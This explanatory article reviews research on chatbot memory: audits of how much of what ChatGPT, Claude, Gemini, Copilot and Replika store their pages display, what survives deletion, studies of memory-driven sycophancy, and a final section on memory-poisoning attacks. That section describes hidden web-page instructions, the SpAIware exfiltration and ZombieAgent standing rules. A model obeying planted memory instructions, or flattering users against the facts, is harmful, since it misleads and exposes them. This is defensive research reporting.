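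Jarin and colleagues write that visible memory reveals around 20% less than the products store. This figure is a difference in percentage points, so it doesn't mean that the pages display about 80% of what is stored. In ChatGPT, specific questions revealed 71.1% of the 83 facts and the page displayed 39.8%, a difference of 31.3 points. The average difference across all five products is 21.2 points, or about 18 facts.

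The gap looks much larger as a share of what the products had stored. Specific questions revealed 174 facts across the five chatbots, while the memory pages displayed 86, about half.

The products also differed widely around this average. For Claude, the subtraction gives zero, because the page and the specific questions each produced 21 facts. But the two sets only partly overlapped and together contained 26 facts, so Claude had stored about five that its page didn't display. This was the smallest gap among the five chatbots. Claude also stored the fewest facts, although they included all the financial ones.

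Some of the missing facts may not have been stored at all. The paper doesn't describe a control account that got the same questions without ever receiving the facts, so it's unclear how often a chatbot could have guessed correctly. It would almost never guess ulcerative colitis, but it might well guess someone's gender or whether they drink. It could also infer a missing fact from one on the page. For example, if the page mentions that someone has an H-1B, a US work visa, the chatbot can infer that they are not a US citizen.

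One correct answer in several attempts was enough for a fact to count, so lucky guesses matter more. Guesses and grading errors may explain a few of ChatGPT's 34 missing facts, but they are very unlikely to explain most of them, because the researchers made the details so unusual.

The counts may also be too low, because a chatbot may have a fact but decline to disclose it. In response to the less direct approaches, Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy 27.5% of the time, more than any other product.

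Many of ChatGPT's missing facts were probably in the notes it derived from past chats, which its page of saved memories had never included.

### Asking the chatbot what it remembers

OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers as another way to review its memory. In the audit, asking this revealed only 26 of ChatGPT's 67 stored facts and five of Claude's 26, fewer than the memory page showed. It was more useful in Gemini and Copilot, where it revealed about half of the stored facts and the page showed nothing.

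Specific questions worked much better, but a chatbot could still wrongly deny having information. When the researchers asked Copilot for a birth date, it replied that it didn't have one, then gave it in response to a less direct request. With all memory on, Copilot gave the person's age only when a task called for it. Replika also revealed health details during tasks that it had not revealed when asked.

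A vegetarian who wants to know whether a chatbot still has information about their diet might therefore learn more by asking for a week of dinners than by asking whether it remembers what they eat. But even if the meal plan is full of meat, the chatbot may still have the information and have failed to use it.

### What remained after deletion

To test deletion, the researchers compared the chatbots' answers after deleting only the chat history with their answers after also deleting the saved memories. The figures below are for the accounts that had received ordinary chats.

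| Product | Specific questions, chats deleted | Specific questions, everything deleted | Less direct requests, chats deleted | Less direct requests, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 6.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 24% | 12.1% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 0.3% |

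These are shares of answers, so they are lower than the shares of facts stored. ChatGPT often disclosed a fact on one attempt and not on the next.

Deleting ChatGPT's saved memories reduced correct answers to specific questions by only about a quarter. ChatGPT could still disclose that one of the invented people had ulcerative colitis, had received H-1B approval and was estranged from their parents, details that guesswork doesn't explain.

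In Copilot, deletion cut correct answers from 33.3% to 1.9% in accounts where the invented people had pasted in documents about themselves. The same steps seemed to have almost no effect in the other accounts.

The difference may come from what the memory page displayed. Copilot's page displayed none of the planted facts in the ordinary accounts and 33 in the accounts with pasted documents. "Delete all" may therefore have removed what was on the page and left anything Copilot had stored elsewhere. Jarin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would also fit ChatGPT, where the page displayed half of the facts and deletion was only partly effective. If this explanation is right, users can't use the button to delete stored facts that the page doesn't display.

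The audit couldn't test Gemini's option to delete memories because it wasn't available in the test accounts. The researchers therefore followed the same steps for "everything deleted" as for "chats deleted". Gemini's drop to zero must have come from something else, such as the extra time or clearing the account's activity again.

A score of zero also doesn't prove that the facts were gone because, as Ramesh points out, an assistant can stop repeating a fact without removing it from memory. Gemini scored zero on specific questions but still disclosed facts in 2.9% of its answers to the less direct requests.

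Claude's 0.6% is about three answers in 500, which could be grading errors. The accounts with pasted documents better support the paper's conclusion that all five products disclosed something after deletion. In those accounts, Claude still answered specific questions correctly 5.0% of the time, and Gemini 7.9%.

The results also varied for reasons unrelated to deletion. When the researchers deleted the chat history, the average disclosure rate fell from 27.5% to 23.8% for specific questions but rose from 20.0% to 24.5% for tasks that required a fact. Deleting chats can't give a chatbot more information, so a change of a few points may be due to chance or a product update. Copilot's one-point drop is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and ChatGPT's eight-point drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

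The audit itself may have raised some of the rates. If a chatbot disclosed an illness in the first round of questions, that answer became part of a new chat. Unless the researchers cleared that chat, the chatbot could have used it in the next round. This would make a surviving fact appear more often, but it wouldn't explain the first disclosure.

### Two days or thirty

The 48-hour wait is the most serious limitation of the ChatGPT deletion results. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, but OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the chat's link to the user's account.

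The steps Jarin and colleagues describe for ChatGPT also didn't include turning off "Reference chat history", which has its own 30-day limit. ChatGPT might have stopped disclosing the facts by the thirtieth day, or the researchers might have needed to turn off that setting too. The audit therefore can't show that ChatGPT keeps deleted information permanently or that OpenAI missed its deadline.

The audit does show that ChatGPT kept using the information after the user had deleted it. OpenAI could keep a deleted chat on its servers for a month without letting ChatGPT draw on it. The company also tells users that even its support team can't restore a deleted chat, so few would expect ChatGPT to reveal the contents two days later. Someone might delete a conversation about drug use before lending a relative their laptop, and the relative could still learn about it by asking ChatGPT an innocent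 health question.

Jarin and colleagues propose a standard of functional deletion, under which a chatbot can no longer retrieve deleted information or use it in later answers and actions. ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika all failed to meet that standard two days after deletion, whatever happened later. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, but users would need to know how long to wait before trusting the result.

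### Pasted text that contains "remember"

When people paste an email or a page of notes into a chatbot for a summary, the text may include a phrase such as "remember this" that the writer meant for someone else. Jarin and colleagues tested whether chatbots would treat such phrases as requests to save information.

Four of the five chatbots stored more facts than they had from ordinary chats. Copilot stored 54 of the 83 facts instead of 33, Claude 39 instead of 26, and Gemini 37 instead of 28. ChatGPT, which had already stored most of them, rose only from 67 to 70. Replika stored about ten fewer.

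The extra facts included some that the products hadn't stored from ordinary chats. Claude had stored none of the details that directly identify a person, such as a legal name, phone number or email address, but it stored half of them when they appeared in pasted text. Gemini went from storing none of the most painful life events, such as a divorce or a bankruptcy, to storing all of them.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the word "remember", because the researchers didn't test the same documents without the trigger phrases. The pasted documents also put many facts together in one block, and the conversations around them were shorter. In a smaller trial with 12 facts, most of the chatbots stored more from pasted text than from explicit requests to remember each fact, which suggests that the word wasn't the whole explanation.

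The result for users is much the same either way. Someone who wanted help shortening a letter may end up with its contents in the chatbot's memory. This can happen by accident, but an attacker could also write a document to cause it.

A chatbot's reply doesn't reliably show whether it saved a fact. Gemini said it had saved the pasted facts in 82.3% of attempts, but the researchers could later find only 37 of the 83. It may have stored others without disclosing them, or confirmed saves that never took place.

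### Memories sent by email

A chatbot with access to a user's email can also disclose what it has in memory. The researchers tested this only with Gemini, because the other products didn't send emails on their own during the experiments. For this test, the researchers left all memory on and used accounts that had received the pasted documents. They counted a fact as disclosed only if it appeared in the email that arrived and hadn't come up in the current conversation.

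Gemini disclosed the fact in 31.9% of attempts and sent 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. It disclosed only about 10% of details that identify a person directly. The total of 59 is higher than the 37 facts found after the chat history was gone, probably because Gemini could still use the old chats.

Jarin and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept. They designed requests that might draw out private facts, so the 31.9% doesn't measure how often Gemini would include one in an ordinary email about a dinner reservation. The result does show that private information can leave Gemini in an email, which the memory controls don't cover. If an email mentions a user's miscarriage, deleting that fact from Gemini's memory doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

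### Products that changed around the audit

Three of the products changed during or soon after the audit, so some figures describe systems that many people no longer use.

The audit began while OpenAI was still moving ChatGPT users to synthesized memory. The researchers used free accounts, which were not the first to get it, and deleted memories through the older "saved memories" settings. Their figure of 33 displayed facts therefore most likely refers to the old list of saved memories.

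No one appears to have repeated the measurement on the memory summary that replaced the list. The summary could show more, since it draws on notes from past chats that the list left out. But OpenAI says the summary may omit details, so the gap between what ChatGPT stores and what it shows is unlikely to have closed completely, though its size may be quite different. The audit's finding that users can't rely on the page still holds for ChatGPT.

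Partway through the audit, Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries. This particularly affects the deletion test, because deleting a chat no longer removes the memories saved from it. Claude's results may therefore describe either system or a mixture of the two. Its small display gap is plausible for both, because each let users read the stored text itself. Anthropic added editable topics only after the audit ended.

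The memory summary that Keverenge described in November makes Gemini's blank result the most clearly outdated. It is unknown whether that page would have displayed all 28 facts. The audit's description may still be accurate for people without access to the page.

None of these changes affects Copilot. It remains the clearest example of a product that had stored dozens of facts but showed users a blank page, though its deletion results depend heavily on the accounts examined.

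All the results come from the accounts of two invented people, who can't represent the range of things users tell chatbots. These two disclosed 83 facts in about 13 conversations, far more than most people would. ChatGPT stored 81% of those facts, but it may not store 81% of what a typical user mentions. This limitation matters less for the display gap, because the researchers looked for the same facts on the page and in the answers.

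Paid accounts could also behave differently. ChatGPT might store more about Plus and Pro users because it gives them a larger memory capacity, but the audit can't show whether their pages would display a larger share of what it stores.

Jarin and colleagues plan to release their software and data, so others could rerun the test on current products. Adding an account that had never received the facts would show how many answers were guesses. Asking the same questions on the thirty-first day would show whether ChatGPT's deletions had merely been slow.

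## Whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had gained access to all of each subscriber's past conversations two weeks before the release, which raised the question of whether memory had contributed.

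Researchers have since tested this directly, and most of the models became more sycophantic when given information about the user. The increases ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 40. No one appears to have published such a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot with the chatbot's own memory feature.

### What OpenAI said about memory

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to training. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, and scores called reward signals make the higher-rated kinds more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

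The update changed how GPT-4o used memory, and OpenAI thought this might have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the update's other changes. The company had also seen users' memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it".

OpenAI gave no figures or examples for either statement. We can't conclude much from this, because its pre-release tests at the time didn't measure sycophancy. The tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

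OpenAI's fix is better evidence. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, then restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. It left memory on and soon extended it to Europe. Memory was therefore probably not the main cause. The remedies in OpenAI's first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also included changes to training and the standing instructions.

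### Thirty-eight students ask whether they were wrong

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the study that came closest to real use. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects from recipes to statistics homework. The researchers then asked several models new questions, with and without information from those chats.

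The researchers first looked at agreement sycophancy, which they define as overly agreeable or flattering answers that protect the user's positive self-image. They took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each one so that any student could plausibly have asked it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?"

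An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the whole history | Change with a memory profile |
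|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. The short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself, but they didn't test the instruction without a profile, so they couldn't separate the two.

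Other results suggest that the model needs very little information to become more agreeable. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length, the rate still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. In the two models where they checked, how well the model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. Almost anyone who asks "Was I wrong?" is hoping to hear "no", so a model can please them without any details about them.

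Perspective sycophancy means presenting information from the user's point of view, for example by explaining a tax policy to a conservative in conservative terms. A model can do this only if it guesses the user's views correctly. If it mistakes a conservative for a liberal, the user will like the liberal explanation less than a neutral one.

To measure this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and inflation. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics. They also rated each model's guess at their political views, and 45% found Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini's.

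On average, adding a student's chat history made no significant difference to the explanations. When a model had guessed the student's politics very accurately, its explanations were closer to the student's views than when it declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and about 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. These shifts are small, but they came from two weeks of chats, and a chatbot with two years of memory would usually have much more information about the user.

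The political test used only whole histories, so it doesn't show what a memory profile would do.

### The same question with and without memories

Researchers can't tell from students' real chats which memory caused which answer. Two other groups therefore used made-up memories, which they could change while keeping the question the same.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 200 neutral questions with a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. Some memories recorded an opinion, some a belief about the user's own identity, and some a claim to expertise. For example, a general question about investing might be paired with a memory that the user considers themselves a skilled investor. The researchers placed the memories in the model's standing instructions, using wording based on what others had extracted from ChatGPT, and collected three answers from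 each of 18 models.

A question counted as failed if any of the model's three answers deferred to the user's beliefs. By this measure, the median failure rate was nearly 98%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59%, and three models failed every question. With only one answer per question, the median would have been about 87%, and GPT-5.2's rate 36%.

The questions were also far from typical, because the researchers used software to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The results show that memories can make models sycophantic, but not how often this happens in ordinary chats.

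In control tests, five of the models answered the same questions with no memories and still failed about 30% of the time on average. So a fair amount of what the test counts as memory-induced sycophancy would have occurred without the memories. The true failure rate in the control tests may be lower, because the model that judged the answers was still given the memories and might have counted answers that matched them by coincidence as sycophantic.

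In another control, the researchers paired 50 questions with memories that belonged to other questions. Failure rates across the models fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, so the content of the memories caused most of the failures. In the students' advice questions, by contrast, unrelated text was sometimes enough to make a model more agreeable. The two results are compatible, because a model can defer to a user's opinion about investing only if it has been given that opinion.

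A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), produced much smaller numbers. Because a chatbot should agree with users who are right, the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, or fails to challenge it, when the user needs correcting. They tested 14 models on SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written for invented people.

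When a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else changed very little.

The effect weakened when other text separated the profile from the message. When the researchers put 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words) of unrelated science, math and coding questions between the two, the rate was only 2.42 points above the rate with no added context. Memory may therefore have its strongest effect at the start of a new chat, when little text separates it from the question.

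Past conversations without a profile also increased inappropriate agreement, by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even if they were with a different person.

How a person wrote the message made more difference than any of this. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages when the sender seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the sender seemed open to it. That gap is about three times the profile's average effect.

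### When a memory should shape the answer

A chatbot that remembers a user is vegetarian should use that memory when they ask for dinner ideas, but it should give them the same answer as anyone else when they ask how much iron is in tofu. It could avoid memory-induced sycophancy by ignoring its memories, but then it couldn't use what it remembers about the user's diet to suggest dinners.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, designed five tasks around this distinction. In three of them, a memory is related to the question but shouldn't decide the answer:

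- **Facts:** A user's fondness for a city doesn't make it the capital.
- **Scope:** A user who likes concise writing may still need a team report that covers every requirement.
- **Evidence:** A user's favorite laptop shouldn't outrank one with better specifications.

In the other two tasks, the chatbot needs the memory to follow a user's current preference after they have changed their mind, or to use a preference to improve a recommendation.

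The researchers tested seven memory systems with two models. On the factual questions, every system made both models less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56% to 63% with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%.

In three of the systems, about 61% of all errors occurred after the software had retrieved the relevant memory, when the model used it badly. A more accurate search wouldn't fix those errors.

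*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies the wider problem of over-personalization, which Google has also warned Gemini users about. Its 1,700 test questions cover irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers as well as sycophancy. Scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it.

Only about a quarter of those questions concern sycophancy, so the headline figures are a poor measure of it. In the separate results for questions that contained a factual mistake, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting the mistake when it had no memory, and between 38 and 44 depending on which of four memory systems it used.

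Some of the questions touched on one of the user's interests but had nothing to do with the user. For example, a marathon runner might ask how the marathon got its name. Software that selects memories by similarity would give the model the runner's training schedule, which the model might work into its answer. Hu and colleagues found that models gave memories more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. This may help explain the unwanted reminders users have complained about.

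### A true memory and a wrong answer

Suppose a parent is helping a child with homework and tells a chatbot, "At school they taught us you can see the Great Wall of China from space with the naked eye." The chatbot explains that this is a myth, but also saves the memory "User learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space."

The entry is accurate, since the parent did learn that at school, and it isn't private or embarrassing. Someone checking the settings page for mistakes would leave it there.

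Months later, the parent is writing a quiz for friends and asks, "Can the Great Wall be seen from space?" The question is neutral, but the product has placed the saved sentence in the context window, where the model may treat it as evidence or as a sign of what the user wants to hear. The model answers that the wall is visible in good conditions. This matches what the parent half remembers, so the parent adds it to the quiz.

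Xiang and colleagues use the Great Wall to illustrate this kind of error. In a preliminary test, they put a plausible but misleading memory before factual questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that a chatbot's corrections tend to be lost when software turns a conversation into memories. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then ran them through Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to their own chatbots. The systems mostly saved what the user had said and discarded the assistant's reply.

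The researchers also counted how often a model that would otherwise have been right switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With memories from the three systems, it switched between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time.

The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. A strong model would therefore probably answer the Great Wall question correctly most of the time. The danger is greater when the user's opinion could pass for a reasonable answer, such as on whether it was fair to read a partner's messages.

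Zep did better than the others because it seems to have kept some of what the assistant said. When the simulated assistant challenged a user's moral misconception instead of supporting it, the rate of switching fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0.

Willison was partly reassured to find that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations contained only the user's messages, but such a record also leaves out any corrections the model made.

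Remembered beliefs can also make answers more accurate. When the simulated user had been right, memories led models to answer correctly 38% to 43% of the science questions they would otherwise have got wrong. The models seem to follow the user's remembered belief whether or not it is true.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied how a chatbot's access to past chats could affect someone learning from it. They had small language models play students and larger ones play teachers, and chose 100 factual questions that the students couldn't answer alone. Students whose teacher had access to their past chats were 10.5% less accurate, on average, than those whose teacher did not. No people took part, so it is unclear how far the result applies to human students, who might check an answer elsewhere.

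### Why the results differ so much

The largest effects come from studies that measured quite different things.

| Study | Where the memories came from | What counted as sycophancy | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Profiles drawn from students' real chats | Advice that never hints the user was wrong | 0 to +45 points |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Invented, and selected because they cause failures | Any of three answers deferring to the user's beliefs | From about 30% (five models) to a median of 98% (18 models) |
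| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Invented one-paragraph profiles | Agreement with a claim that needs correcting | +0.3 to +21.4 points |
| Bensal and colleagues | Notes that commercial software made from simulated chats | GPT-5.2 switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one | +1.5 to +2.6 points (science), +12.4 to +35.5 (moral) |
| Xiang and colleagues | Notes that seven systems made from simulated chats | DeepSeek-V4-Flash following a memory on a factual question | +13 to +24 points |

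Much of the variation comes from the questions. A misremembered scientific fact conflicts with what the model learned in training, while a question about someone's behavior leaves the model more room to take their side. The choice of memories also matters. Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately chose memories that would cause problems, while most of the students' chats were unrelated to the conflicts on which the students were later judged.

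The effect also varies by model. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in the students' test, and Claude 4.6 Opus changed little in SycoDrift. Newer models may still have the problem, though. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in PersistBench, but with memories from Mem0 it adopted the user's wrong moral answer about 41% of the time.

None of these studies tested a consumer chatbot with its own memory. The researchers used developer APIs, which don't include the consumer products' memory features, so they had to supply the memories themselves, along with instructions on how to use them.

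The real products could be less sycophantic, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may tell their models to treat memories with caution, or may leave most of them out when the question is factual. They could also be more sycophantic, because a consumer chatbot may have years of conversations to draw on, and its instructions may encourage it to personalize. Anthropic hasn't published the results of its own tests of Claude's memory.

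Researchers could test whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic without the companies' help. Volunteers could ask the same question twice in their own accounts, once with memory on and once in a chat that doesn't use it, and the researchers could compare the answers. Jain and colleagues recommend field studies of this kind.

### What a user could notice or fix

The parent writing the quiz would have trouble noticing a problem because the answer sounds normal and the saved entry is true. ChatGPT might list the entry as a source, but it doesn't do so reliably. Jain and colleagues suggest going further by keeping the user's profile visible at the top of the chat and marking which details the chatbot used.

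The most practical check is to ask again without memory, using an unpersonalized temporary chat in ChatGPT or "Try without personalization" in Gemini. This is useful for questions such as whether a business plan is good or who was right in an argument, because agreement sycophancy affects this kind of advice. If the two answers disagree, the user at least knows to look further.

When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?", its average performance fell by between 9.9% and 27.7%, depending on the memory system. The question seemed to make the model more likely to keep answers that memory had shaped, or to abandon correct ones.

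Inviting disagreement when first asking a question probably helps more. In SycoDrift, the models were much less likely to endorse a mistaken claim when the message seemed open to correction. But the study compared different messages, so it didn't show that adding "Tell me if I'm wrong" to a particular question would have the same effect.

Editing memory should work best against a specific belief. If the parent deletes the Great Wall entry and the chat it came from, the chatbot no longer has that belief to defer to. The test with swapped memories supports this, because most failures disappeared once the relevant memories were gone. But it is hard to know which entries to delete, because "User learned at school that..." looks as harmless as "User has two cats."

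Users can also change what gets saved by admitting a mistake. On the moral questions in Bensal and colleagues' test, models later adopted the simulated user's mistake 42.1% of the time with Mem0 and 31.0% with MemOS. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, those rates fell to 6.9% and 5.8%. So if the parent had replied, "Oh, I was wrong about that," the chatbot might have saved a better memory. But people rarely concede a point to a chatbot, especially once they have the answer they needed.

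Nobody has tested whether a later correction on the settings page would work as well. A correction would probably work better if the user also removed the old entry. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of changed preferences, Qwen3-8B with Mem0 was right 53% of the time when it retrieved only the updated memory, but 26% when it retrieved the old one as well.

Editing memories is less likely to help with general agreeableness. In the students' test, models' tendency to take the user's side didn't depend on any particular detail, so there may be no single entry that a user could delete to stop it. Even if a user deletes every opinion from their memory page, the chatbot could still tell them they did nothing wrong.

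### Fixes that developers have tested

The most promising fixes change what the software saves. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and separately tested how each affected the system's recall of ordinary facts from long conversations.

| Version | Wrong moral answers adopted | Wrong science answers adopted | Recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
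| Assistant's messages included when making memories | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Mem0's notes replaced with a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

A summary that covered both sides of the conversation cut the problem by more than two-thirds without harming recall, which suggests that memory doesn't have to increase sycophancy as much as it does in these systems. But the summaries couldn't revise old information, so the researchers expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate. Including the assistant's messages also had a flaw, because the software often combined the mistake and its correction into one confused opinion and attributed it to the user.

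Limiting which memories reach the model can reduce sycophancy, but it can also withhold memories the model needs. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to pass along only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that required a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the memories instead, sycophancy hardly changed.

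Instructions have a similar drawback. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, reminding DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate improved its handling of conflicts between memory and evidence by up to 31.6%, but made its personal recommendations 13% to 21% worse. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. The ones that reduced over-personalization most also tended to weaken the model's recall of useful facts.

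Pulipaka and colleagues used another model to refine the chatbot's instructions based on examples of failures. The refined instructions were to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. Compared with a blanket instruction to ignore memory, they gave a better balance between avoiding sycophancy and using helpful memories.

Sun and colleagues' software examines a model's internal activity as it processes a question, estimates whether the personal information is interfering with its recall of facts, and if so reduces or removes that influence. Across three open models, this raised the combined score on factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average. Users can't install anything like this in ChatGPT or Gemini because only the providers can access those models' internal activity.

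A prose summary can record that a user believed something and later learned it was false, a detail that a one-line entry easily loses. But users can check and delete one-line entries more easily, so the summaries that made models less sycophantic in this test could also be harder for people to correct.

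## False memories planted by attackers and advertisers

People outside a conversation can also put false information into a chatbot's memory. Security researchers have done this in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with ordinary-looking documents, and at least 31 companies have tried to make chatbots remember them as trusted sources. The standard advice is to review memories and delete anything suspicious. This works for crude entries when the product displays everything it stores, but some products don't, and a well-made false memory looks like a genuine preference.

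### How a web page becomes a memory

Suppose someone shopping for hiking boots asks a chatbot to summarize an online buying guide. The chatbot fetches the page and adds its text to the context window, next to the user's request. The page includes a hidden instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, for chatbots to remember that the reader prefers a certain brand.

As in any prompt injection, the model may treat the hidden sentence as an instruction from the user. In this case it saves "User prefers Alder boots." The summary may still be good, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

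A month later, the user starts a new chat and asks which boots to buy for a trip to Scotland. The chatbot recommends Alder because the saved entry is in its context window, even though the buying guide no longer is. A memory injection, which security researchers usually call memory poisoning, can affect later chats after succeeding once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to reach the model each time.

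*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this a direct write, because the outside text contains a request to save the memory. It also describes inferred writes, in which the text contains no such request. A page could state a false fact that looks useful, and the model could save it because its standing instructions are to save useful facts. Software that condenses a long conversation into notes can also save a false fact that the chatbot read along the way. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none on such a page.

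In tests on two AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as email to carry out tasks, the attacks succeeded about half the time on average. They succeeded more often against agents that saved and used memories more readily.

### Rehberger's reports to OpenAI and Google

In May 2024, three months after OpenAI began testing memory, Johann Rehberger reported to the company that a website or document could write false memories into ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes what happened next.

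In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration with much worse consequences. ChatGPT's Mac app had a flaw that could leak a conversation to an outside server, and he planted a memory containing an instruction to exploit it. Because ChatGPT received that memory in every new chat, the app kept sending him everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, while the user saw nothing unusual.

OpenAI had known about this kind of leak since April 2023 and had partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the Mac app came out later with the same weakness. OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the app stopped the data from leaking, but a website or document could still plant any memory. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly.

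OpenAI's distinction between safety and security is somewhat reasonable, because engineers can close a particular leak but no single repair stops a model from following instructions in the text it reads. In practice, though, the company blocked the most alarming use of false memories and left open the method of planting them for other uses.

Rehberger published a similar attack on Gemini in February 2025. Google had trained Gemini not to change a user's memories just because a document contained an instruction to do so. Rehberger's document got around this by having Gemini ask the user a harmless question and save false memories after the user answered. Gemini saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

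Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it said that an attacker would have to trick the user into summarizing a malicious document, and that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect. The first reason was never very reassuring, since people often ask chatbots to summarize documents they didn't write. The second has become weaker since early 2025, when Gemini's saved facts were a feature for paying subscribers. Gemini now learns from past chats by default and can send emails that draw on its memory.

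According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, when the attack made Gemini save false memories, Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the full list of saved memories. An attentive user could have deleted the false ones within a minute.

### Standing orders and altered records

In January 2026, the security company Radware published *ZombieAgent*, which describes several attacks on ChatGPT accounts connected to services such as Gmail. In one, the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it. Following these rules, it checked for new instructions from the attacker every time the user sent a message and saved any sensitive information the user mentioned.

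The first rule let the attacker change the instructions later without editing the memory again. A user who found the rule would know that something was wrong, but not what ChatGPT had been doing.

Radware also altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack doesn't need to send any data out, so a fix like the one from 2024 wouldn't prevent it.

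Radware reported its findings on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* noted that Radware gave no details of the fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI stopped files from writing to memory or only blocked the ways Radware had found to steal data.

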